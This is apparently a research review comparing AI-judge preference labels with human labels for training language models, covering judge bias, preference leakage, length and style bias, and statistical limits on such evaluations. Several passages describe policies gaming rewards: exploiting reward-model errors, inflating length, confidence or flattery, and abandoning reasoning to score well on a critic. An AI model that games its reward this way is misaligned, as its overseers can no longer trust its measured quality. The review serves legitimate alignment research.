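Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is about evaluating new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many labels the judge supplies. The theorem assumes that each answer is scored 0 or 1 and that the debiasing method gives an unbiased estimate of the average score. A slightly weaker version allows judge scores between 0 and 1.

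If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that is no more accurate than the model mis-scores at least 10% of its answers. At that error rate, the judge is most informative if it catches all the model's mistakes and also rejects another 10% of its answers, which are correct. Only half of the answers it rejects are then wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by 1.8. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, this factor approaches its limit of 2 but never reaches it.

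The earlier formula can give values above 2 because the argument in this example does not always apply to win rates. It requires the judge to disagree with people at least as often as the policy loses. When two policies are evenly matched, any judge that does better than chance disagrees with people less than half the time, so the formula's value can exceed 2 once agreement passes about 85%. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than a factor of two, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

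Neither result limits how many human labels a judge can save in policy training. Both concern an unbiased estimate of a single average, but a policy can improve without such an estimate. It needs labels that usually identify the better answer on many different prompts, and a biased judge may provide these if its bias is small compared with the differences in quality between answers. Lee and colleagues' policy trained only on synthetic labels tied with their policy trained on human labels, even though the judge's agreement rate would reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a win rate by less than a factor of two. A judge can also save fewer human labels in training than the formulas suggest, because the policy may learn to exploit a bias that would have little effect on an average.

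### Active selection with a biased judge

Choosing comparisons for the information they provide, as in active learning with human labels, can create new errors when an LLM judge supplies some of the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge is calibrated, meaning that people prefer the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning 70% of the time on average. The judge's errors on different kinds of comparisons may cancel out in that average, but stop cancelling when active selection changes the mix of comparisons.

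Suppose the judge always gives the more detailed answer a 70% chance of being preferred. People prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time on factual questions and 60% of the time on requests for advice. With equal numbers of each, people prefer the detailed answer 70% of the time overall, so the judge is calibrated. Then suppose a selection rule favors close contests and takes 90% of its comparisons from the requests for advice. People prefer the detailed answer in only 62% of the selected comparisons, but the judge still gives it a 70% chance, so the reward model learns to score detailed answers too highly.

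Du and colleagues write this effect as

$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{original}} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta\,x\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the judge's probability minus people's, $x$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $\omega$ is how much more often the rule selects a comparison than it appeared in the original data. The expectation is over the original data. In the example, $x$ is 1 for the more detailed answer. The original errors of −0.10 and +0.10 cancel, but after selection they average +0.08.

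Their method, *Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design*, estimates people's preferences and the judge's deviations together. It models the judge's preference as the difference in human reward plus a separate term for the judge's quirks. Some comparisons seem informative about the reward but could equally reflect those quirks. With one number for the reward and one for the quirk, the information that remains about people's preferences is

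$$A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $A$ is the information about the reward, $D$ the information about the quirk, and $C$ the overlap between them. Suppose one set of comparisons has $A = 1$, $C = 0.8$ and $D = 1$, and another has $A = 0.7$, $C = 0.2$ and $D = 1$. A rule that ignored the overlap would choose the first set, but the second leaves 0.66 units of information about people's preferences and the first only 0.36. The full method also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the policy's behaviour.

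The researchers tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They used recorded labels from 17 judges, with budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured regret, here the loss from following a policy based on the estimated reward instead of one based on a reference reward fitted to human labels. The method's average regret was 29.1% lower than that of an otherwise identical rule that ignored the overlap with the judge's quirks, and 59% lower than with randomly chosen comparisons.

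The improvement in predicting people's choices was far smaller. On held-out comparisons, the method was 58.27% accurate, compared with 58.21% for the matched rule and 58.22% for random selection. Du and colleagues used linear rewards on text representations from an existing model and did not train a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower regret would lead to better answers.

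The method also needs data from which to learn the judge's quirks. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in the budgets. At the summarization price, those human labels would cost about $5,700, compared with $343 for the largest human budget in the experiment. In their simulations, the method did worse than the rule that did not account for the judge's quirks when such earlier data was scarce.

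## Trained models compared head to head

The clearest test of synthetic labels is to train two policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts and answer pairs, and change only the source of the labels. ALMoST's developers did not run this test, since they never trained the same LLaMA model on human comparisons. Lee and colleagues ran it on three tasks and asked people to judge the results. Their study is the strongest direct evidence that AI labels can match human ones.

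### Three tasks, two sources of labels

The policies and reward models were all extra-small PaLM 2 models. For summaries, Lee and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. For helpful and harmless conversation, they started from a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions. They trained the reward models on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of conversation, using either the original human labels or labels from an AI judge. In the main experiment, the judge was the largest PaLM 2 model.

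For summaries and helpfulness, evaluators ranked the policies' answers without ties. Longer answers tend to win, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts a win from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpfulness | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
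| AI labels over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size judge over SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring over SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct scoring over same-size judge | 60% | 56% | – | – |

Length accounts for more than half of each policy's lead over the SFT model on summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels. Correcting for length also moved the direct comparison between the two policies from 50% to 47%, a surprisingly large shift given that their summaries differed by three characters on average.

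For harmlessness, evaluators rated each answer separately because many pairs of answers were equally safe. They judged 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels. The 12-point advantage for AI labels was statistically significant, and correcting for answer length widened it to 13 points. But the evaluators did not rate how useful these answers were. A model that refused every request would have scored close to 100%, so the result doesn't show that AI labels produced a better assistant overall.

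Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never gave, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question the post's author hadn't asked. When people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two policies' scores did not differ significantly.

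### Smaller judges, direct scores and mixed labels

The largest PaLM 2 is much bigger than the policy it helped train, so some of the improvement could have come from the larger model's greater ability. To test this, the researchers used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge for summaries. It agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons, against 78.0% for the large judge, but the policy trained with it beat the SFT model 68% of the time. The three-point difference from the large judge's policy was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and disappeared after the length correction.

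This is hard to reconcile with their experiment on the judge's prompt, where raising the agreement rate by only two points produced a policy that people preferred 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Agreement with people evidently matters in some cases, but there are too few runs to tell how much agreement a policy needs.

Direct scoring, in which the judge scores each answer during training, also used the extra-small model. For helpfulness, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, so the policy improved without help from a stronger model. Direct scoring's win rates over SFT were higher than those of the policies trained on human labels, by one point on summaries and two on helpfulness. Each method was compared with the SFT model separately, so these differences are weak evidence that direct scoring is better than human labels.

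*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) provides one possible reason why direct scores work well. It compared human labels with two kinds of judgement from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When the model scored the answers separately, the higher score matched the human choice on 79.3% of Reddit summaries, 74.3% of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons. When it chose between two answers, agreement was 72.8%, 68.1% and 60.3%. These pairwise figures average agreement over both orders of the answers, so a comparison counts as half right if the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner, which can recover the right label in some of those cases. The advantage of separate scores would probably be smaller with their method.

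Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve on human labels alone in Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment. The policy trained with a reward model based on both kinds of label beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. People favoured the human-label policy by 52% to 48% in a direct comparison, but neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest instead collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then asking people to compare the improved policy's answers.

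### Less accurate reward models, equal policies

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, but none of the policies trained with them did clearly worse.

| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Human evaluation of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Even |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | Even |
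| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels ahead by 12 points |

The accuracy test favours models trained on human labels, because the same labellers supplied both the training and the test comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models for InstructGPT were 2.8 points less accurate on comparisons from labellers whose work was not in the training data. An effect of similar size could explain about half of the 5.1-point gap on summaries, but only about a third of the 8.2-point gap on helpfulness.

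The two reward models for summaries also had different starting points, the plain extra-small PaLM 2 for the human-label model and the SFT model for the AI-label model. Lee and colleagues tried both starting points for each. The gap was 6.3 points when both started from the plain model and 4.5 when both started from the SFT model, so the starting point explains little of the difference.

AI and human labels may differ mostly on pairs where the choice matters little. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) examined disagreements between people and OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model they had trained on some of Anthropic's human comparisons. In one case, a user asked which vegetables are healthiest, and the human labeler chose a reply that only asked the user to clarify, while the model chose one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

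The small model's choice matched the human choice in 60.6% of comparisons. When the choices differed, a separate reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. The two answers' scores differed by only 0.36 points on average in these cases, compared with 2.27 when the choices matched. If the reward model is a fair measure of quality, most disagreements were between answers of similar quality, and training on either label would have had a similar effect on quality. But the reward model is also imperfect, and close scores could also mean that its scores don't reflect something people notice.

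A reward model's accuracy on old comparisons may also not predict well how it behaves during training. The test summaries came from OpenAI's models and Reddit users, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores PaLM 2's own summaries, and the human-label model's advantage may not extend to those. In Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment on the judge's prompt, the more accurate of two reward models produced the worse policy.

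All these explanations assume that the policies really were equally good. The evaluation might instead have been too imprecise to detect a real difference.

### How much a tie can show

A test that finds no significant difference does not establish that two policies are equally good. The range of differences that the data could have missed depends on the number of items and on how much the raters agree. If $k$ people rate each of $n$ items, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is

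$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{4kn}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' choices. Lee and colleagues measured agreement among their three raters with a statistic called Kendall's $W$, which ranged from 0.6 to 0.7. This corresponds to an average correlation of $(3W-1)/2$ between two raters' rankings, or 0.40 to 0.55. At a correlation of 0.5, three raters give only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

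The study divided roughly 2,000 items among all its human evaluations. With 500 items, a 50% result has a 95% confidence interval of 46.4% to 53.6%.

To judge whether that interval is narrow enough, it helps to convert win rates into reward differences with the Bradley–Terry formula. A win rate of $w$ implies a difference of

$$g = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The human-label policy beat the SFT model 73% of the time, a gain of 0.99 in log-odds. If the AI-label policy's true win rate against the human-label policy were only 46.4%, it would fall 0.14 short, missing 14% of that gain.

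| Items, with three raters each | 95% interval around 50% | Largest share of the human-label gain that the AI-label policy could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 44.9% to 55.1% | 20% |
| 500 | 46.4% to 53.6% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 48.2% to 51.8% | 7% |

On these figures, training on AI labels produced most of the gain that human labels did on summaries, which is useful even without parity. The result looks weaker after correcting for length. The human-label policy's gain shrinks to 0.45, and the corrected 47% in the direct comparison implies that the AI-label policy missed 27% of that gain. If the interval is as wide as for 500 items, the shortfall could be anywhere from nothing to 59%. The correction adds uncertainty, so the true range is probably wider.

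Results also varied between evaluations of the same method. The standard AI-label recipe beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the experiment on prompts. For human labels, the length-corrected win rate was 61% in the main experiment and 67% in the experiment on mixed labels. These differences of four and six points are larger than the two-point difference between label sources.

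To demonstrate equivalence, researchers would have to decide how large a loss they could accept. Suppose they want to show that AI labels retain at least 90% of the human-label gain on summaries, which means ruling out a win rate below 47.5%. If the two policies are equally good, an evaluation of about 4,250 items with one rater each has a 90% chance of ruling that out. At $0.67 a judgement, the evaluation would cost about $2,850, compared with $61,600 for a full set of human labels.

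A tie also means little if neither policy has learned much. Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved on the SFT model after the length correction. The two sources could easily have tied there, but that would not have shown whether one can replace the other.

### Human labels ahead by five points

A second comparison with human evaluators favoured human labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for testing preference-training methods without paying people for every experiment. To check it, they also trained models on real human labels.

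AlpacaFarm fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 example answers, then had it write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers who had passed a screening test chose the better answer in each pair, for $3,000 in total, or $0.30 per pair. One model was trained on these labels, a second on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and a third on labels from 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with a quarter of the labels reversed at random to imitate human inconsistency.

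Each policy was trained with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF projects use. Crowdworkers compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Source of labels | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| None (SFT model) | 44% |
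| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |

GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half the improvement that human labels did. The standard error of these win rates is about 1.7 points, so the true difference between human and GPT-4 labels could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. GPT-4's labels may be only slightly worse than human labels, but this result isn't evidence that they are equally good.

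GPT-4 matched human judgements 65% of the time, almost the same as the 66% for a person, so the agreement rate would not have predicted a shortfall. That rate measures how often a judge differs from people, but the judge's effect on a policy also depends on whether those differences follow a pattern.

Several features of this experiment made human labels harder to match than in Lee and colleagues' study. People labelled answers from the same SFT model that the researchers then trained, whereas Lee and colleagues used summaries from other models, which may have made their human labels less useful. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data also evaluated the finished policies, so the human-label policy had learned its evaluators' preferences. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from older datasets collected by other organizations. The instructions were also more varied than requests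 to summarize a Reddit post. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify which feature mattered most.

The third policy shows that random errors in the labels also do harm. If 70% of people prefer an answer and a quarter of the labels are reversed, only 60% of the recorded labels favour it. That is half as far from an even split, so measuring the preference equally well takes about four times as many labels. The 10,000 noisy labels therefore provided at most about as much information as 2,500 clean ones, and the policy ended up no better than the SFT model.

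Consistent labels can also hide the point at which further training makes a model worse. When Dubois and colleagues used human labels, the win rate rose as training increased the reward, then fell as the policy began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They saw no such fall when GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the policies. A team relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it could train for much longer than was safe. It would also have chosen best-of-1,024 sampling over PPO, although people preferred the PPO model's answers.

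Synthetic labels worked much better for choosing between training methods. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 models using simulated labels and evaluators, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the one from human labels and evaluators. The simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $300 for human labels. A project could therefore use synthetic labels to choose its method and settings, then spend its budget for human labels on the final training run.

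### Comparisons that only models judged

Two other studies trained policies on human and synthetic labels but used models to evaluate those policies. Their results are harder to interpret because models and people can have different preferences.

Tao and Li split 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons into two parts. They trained OPT-125M on the human labels in one part and used it to relabel the other. They then trained larger policies with DPO on the second part, using either its original human labels or those from OPT-125M. GPT-4 compared the policies on 100 conversations and rated the two versions about equal for each of five models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters.

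With 100 conversations, a 50% result has a margin of error of about ten points. A separate reward model scored the policies trained on synthetic labels as high as or higher than those trained on human labels, on both conversations and Reddit summaries. Results stayed close even when OPT-125M was trained on only a sixteenth of the human labels, or about 6,250 comparisons, which would cost roughly $4,200 at the summarization price of $0.67 each.

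One of Tao and Li's additional experiments suggests that policies could score well in this set-up almost regardless of their labels. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy only on comparisons where OPT-125M had contradicted the human label. Its average reward still rose by 1.79 points over the untrained base model, compared with 2.61 when they used all the synthetic labels. They take this as a sign that many of the contradictory labels were reasonable, which fits the close scores on those pairs. But the policies also went through SFT before DPO, so much of the gain may come from learning to answer like an assistant at all. If training only on labels that contradict the human ones gives more than two-thirds of the improvement, a tie between two ordinary sources of labels is not very surprising.

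Xu and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare their summaries with the SFT model's. The win rate over the SFT model was 60.2% with human labels, 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels, and 56.4% with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini. The choice between the two AI labelers therefore made more difference than the choice between GPT-4o and people.

On Anthropic's conversations, the policy trained on human labels did clearly better than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels (55.7% to 49.2%), which was no better than the SFT model. However, a reward model had corrected some of the human labels in both datasets before training, which may explain part of their lead.

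AI judges and people can agree on which policy is better but disagree about the size of its lead. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small evaluation of one policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%, with ties on about 23%. The majority of human raters preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%, with ties on about 41%. The raters were not experts, so they may have missed real differences that the AI judges noticed. But when two policies are nearly equal, an AI judge that rarely declares a tie could decide many comparisons based on its own preferences.

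### Imitating the stronger model

Most of these experiments measure improvement over an SFT model, so a weak SFT model makes any source of labels look more valuable. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model's labels are more useful as training data than its own answers. They trained no policy on human labels, but their results affect how to interpret the gains from synthetic labels.

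"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared two ways of using GPT-4 to train the same base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, the models learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. This often raised the win rate by more than ten points compared with imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. In the second, the models learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, and they did as well or better without any preference training. When GPT-4 also wrote the example answers for the first method, adding its preference labels brought little or no further gain. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

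The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the model that supplied the labels also judged the answers. Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitation moves the student's answers close to the teacher's. Preference training can only make the student's better answers more common, so it can't teach a student to write answers above the 80th percentile if the student almost never writes them already. A student that sometimes writes such answers could overtake its teacher through preference training.

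The choice of base model affected the win rate more than which model wrote the answers used for training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 71.1% of comparisons after DPO on its own answers and 68.5% after DPO on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model won 45.0% after DPO on its own answers and 47.6% after DPO on Mistral's.

Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment had a similar mismatch. The SFT model learned from Reddit users' summaries, and evaluators preferred both finished policies to those summaries about 80% of the time. The large PaLM 2 judge could probably have written better examples, and a policy trained to imitate them might have needed preference labels of either kind less. This makes the 71% and 73% win rates over SFT less impressive, but it doesn't affect the comparison between human and AI labels, because both policies started from the same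 SFT model.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it harder to write an excellent answer than to recognize one, so their comparisons can teach a model more than their example answers can. For a language model, writing an answer may cost less than comparing two, which requires reading both. A project with access to a much stronger model should therefore try imitating its answers before paying for its labels, if the model's licence allows this.

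### The range of tasks

These comparisons cover short summaries, general instructions and conversations that ordinary people can judge. Lee and colleagues limited summaries to 128 tokens. A tie on such a task is weak evidence about labels for a legal argument or a long program, where the judge may miss errors that an expert would catch. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

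The judge was also usually much stronger than the policy. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a judge. Lee and colleagues' results with a judge the same size as the policy suggest that the judge isn't always required to be much stronger, but they never directly compared the policy trained with that judge to the one trained on human labels.

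| Study and task | Policy | Judge that supplied the labels | Comparisons labelled | Evaluator | Result for AI labels and human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Large | About 92,000 | People | 50% each head to head; 47% and 53% after length correction |
| Lee and colleagues, helpfulness | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Large | Over 40,000 | People | 52% and 48% head to head |
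| Lee and colleagues, harmlessness | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Large | Over 40,000 | People | 88% and 76% of answers harmless |
| Dubois and colleagues, general instructions | LLaMA, 7 billion | GPT-4 | 10,000 | People, from the group that labelled the training data | 50% and 55% against Davinci003 |
| Tao and Li, conversations | Five models, 1.3 to 7 billion | OPT-125M, trained on human labels | 50,000 to 94,000 | GPT-4 | About 50% each head to head |
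| Xu and colleagues, summaries | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | GPT-4o | About 92,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% and 60.2% over SFT |
| Xu and colleagues, conversations | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | GPT-4o | About 161,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% and 55.7% over SFT |

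## Where synthetic labels depart from what people prefer

In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, the judge disagreed with people on 22% of comparisons, yet the policy trained on its labels tied with the one trained on human labels. Disagreements matter little when the two answers are about equally good or the errors cancel out, but they matter much more when they consistently favour one kind of answer, because training makes the policy write more answers of that kind.

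### Length and style

Longer answers win more often in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). AI judges also tend to favour long answers, though not in quite the same way as people do.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, describes AI judges that rewarded longer answers over concise ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The developers tried to remove this bias before training, but it often appeared anyway during reinforcement learning. So they tracked answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without solving more tasks. This check works only if developers can measure success without the judge, which is much easier for mathematics than for conversation.

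Simpler remedies subtract a length penalty from the reward or add a similar term to the DPO loss. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested both and found that they shortened answers only to a limited extent.

Reward models trained to have no length bias may still give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports four rank correlations between reward and length for such models, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. Some correlation is reasonable, since a longer answer can be more complete. After a correction to the scores, one correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 and the others did not change significantly.

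Too strong a correction can also reverse the bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took its reward from a *critic*, a model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The critic's raw scores favoured short answers. Four corrections, from weakest to strongest, changed the length of the policy's answers by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. The change in length did not itself make answers more correct. The policy exploited whatever link between length and reward remained.

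Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another. Suppose long answers also tend to sound confident and flatter the user, and all three features predict the labels. If developers stop the reward model from using length, it can still use the other two, and the policy then gains more reward from confidence and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies these two features as the most likely to replace length. Shorter answers therefore don't necessarily mean a less biased reward, and a team that corrects for length should check other features too.

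### Answers that resemble the judge's own

Language models can recognize their own writing to some extent, and they tend to prefer it. This *self-preference* affects the labels whenever the judge's own answers are among the candidates. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Preview, the judge for the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, ranks itself one place higher there than human voters rank it on LMArena. A difference of one place for one model is weak evidence, and people and judges could also differ for other reasons.

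Li and colleagues mainly studied a less obvious problem called *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a model because that model learned from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students against one another.

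If $w_{\text{own}}$ is a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and $w_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival student's teacher, the leakage for that student is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The *preference leakage score* is the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both teachers' win rates for that student, averaged over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 62% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini with 7-billion-parameter Mistral students is close to this.

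| Link between the student and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's example answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled comparisons, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

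The 5.2% for DPO is the most relevant figure for synthetic preference labels. It suggests that a judge's labels pass on much less of its style than its answers do. But many recipes use the same model to write answers and to label preferences, and those recipes have the larger problem. Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew steadily as the share of synthetic answers in the training data rose, with no safe threshold, and that it was greatest in the smallest student models.

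The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, so recognition does not explain why they favoured those answers. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive ways of writing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing differences in formatting had almost the same effect.

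Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had labelled. Without any remedy, GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from a related student 17.8 points more often than it wrongly chose the rival answer. Asking GPT-4 to reason lowered this difference to 15.6, while changing the prompt and paraphrasing the answers each raised it slightly. Calibrating GPT-4's scores on a separate set of examples worked best, lowering the difference to 7.3. Some bias remained, and Du and colleagues showed that a calibrated judge can become biased again when a project changes which comparisons it labels.

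### Facts the judge cannot check

A judge can compare the tone of two answers without knowing whether either is true. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and the judge knows the right answer to 60% of the questions. On the rest, it chooses the answer that sounds more confident, which is correct only 40% of the time. Its labels are then right on

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 76\%$$

of comparisons. This looks respectable, but on every question that the judge can't answer, its labels teach the policy to sound confident, and they favour the wrong answer more often than not. People without the relevant knowledge can make the same mistake.

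*Unlocking the Critic* shows that training can go badly when a model's estimate of correctness replaces a real check. With the critic's raw scores as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning and shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The reward overstated the answers' true accuracy by 0.19 at first and by 0.70 later. Accuracy on a validation set fell by 17 points after 100 steps and by 32 after 230. This critic estimated correctness rather than comparing answers, so the figures don't carry over to preference judges, but a policy can exploit the errors of either.

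The best remedy is to check the answer directly, by running a program or comparing a result with a known solution. Most legal or medical advice can't be checked this way, and the head-to-head studies of AI and human labels did not cover these fields. A small annotation budget is therefore probably better spent on expert labels in law and medicine than on labels for everyday conversation.

### When more training makes answers worse

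As training continues, the model increasingly exploits errors in the reward, a problem called *over-optimization*. The reward keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers rises at first and then falls.

A simple example shows why. Suppose training lengthens a policy's answers by an amount $x$, and this changes their true quality by $2x - x^2$. Quality improves until $x = 1$, where the gain is 1, and then declines. Now suppose the reward also includes a bonus of $b$ for each unit of length:

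$$r(x) = 2x - x^2 + bx$$

A judge that likes long answers adds a bonus to the reward, and $b$ sets the size of that bonus. The reward is highest at $x = 1 + b/2$, where the true gain is $1 - b^2/4$. Training to the highest reward therefore keeps three-quarters of the possible gain when $b = 1$ and none of it when $b = 2$. When $b = 3$, the answers end up worse than they were before training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed reward model in place of people. True reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how this depends on the number of comparisons, so Aouad and colleagues looked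 for one.

They modelled the possible answers as having normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and the dataset has $M$ comparisons, its average gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, the labels contain too little information to support further gains, and moving the policy further risks making it worse.

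To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward it reached. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results barely distinguish these two curves, but they clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

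The best possible gain grows very slowly with the number of labels, which limits the value of cheap ones. At the summarization prices, $5,500 buys either 92,000 synthetic labels or about 8,200 human ones. If the best possible gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the larger set raises it by only about 13%. Even that figure assumes unbiased labels, because the model that labelled the comparisons in this test also defined true quality. Aouad and colleagues did not test their rule with human preferences or by training a policy. A project also can't easily use the rule to set $K$, because nobody can read $p$ off a dataset.

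*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO still over-optimizes although it has no separate reward model, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. According to the survey, retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

#### Do AI-labelled rewards fail sooner?

No one appears to have directly measured whether rewards learned from AI labels fail sooner than those learned from human labels. The closest evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues, who saw win rates rise and then fall when people supplied the labels, but only rise when GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results.

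They suggest that inconsistent human labels make the reward model less accurate. They measured inconsistency by how often one label contradicted the majority of three others. This happened 35% of the time for people, 10% for GPT-4, and 43% for the simulated annotators with deliberately reversed labels. Those annotators did reproduce the rise and fall.

Consistent labels probably let a reward model copy the judge more accurately and so delay the point at which the judge would rate the policy's outputs as getting worse. But people might notice a decline much earlier. To find out, researchers would have to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with synthetic labels and one with human labels, and ask people to judge the resulting policies at several points during training. A project without such evidence can save several versions of its policy and have people compare them, instead of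 keeping the version with the highest reward.

### Synthetic comparisons and safety

Synthetic labels have produced some of the best results on harmlessness and some of the worst. Lee and colleagues' evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some synthetic comparisons made models far more likely to comply with harmful requests.

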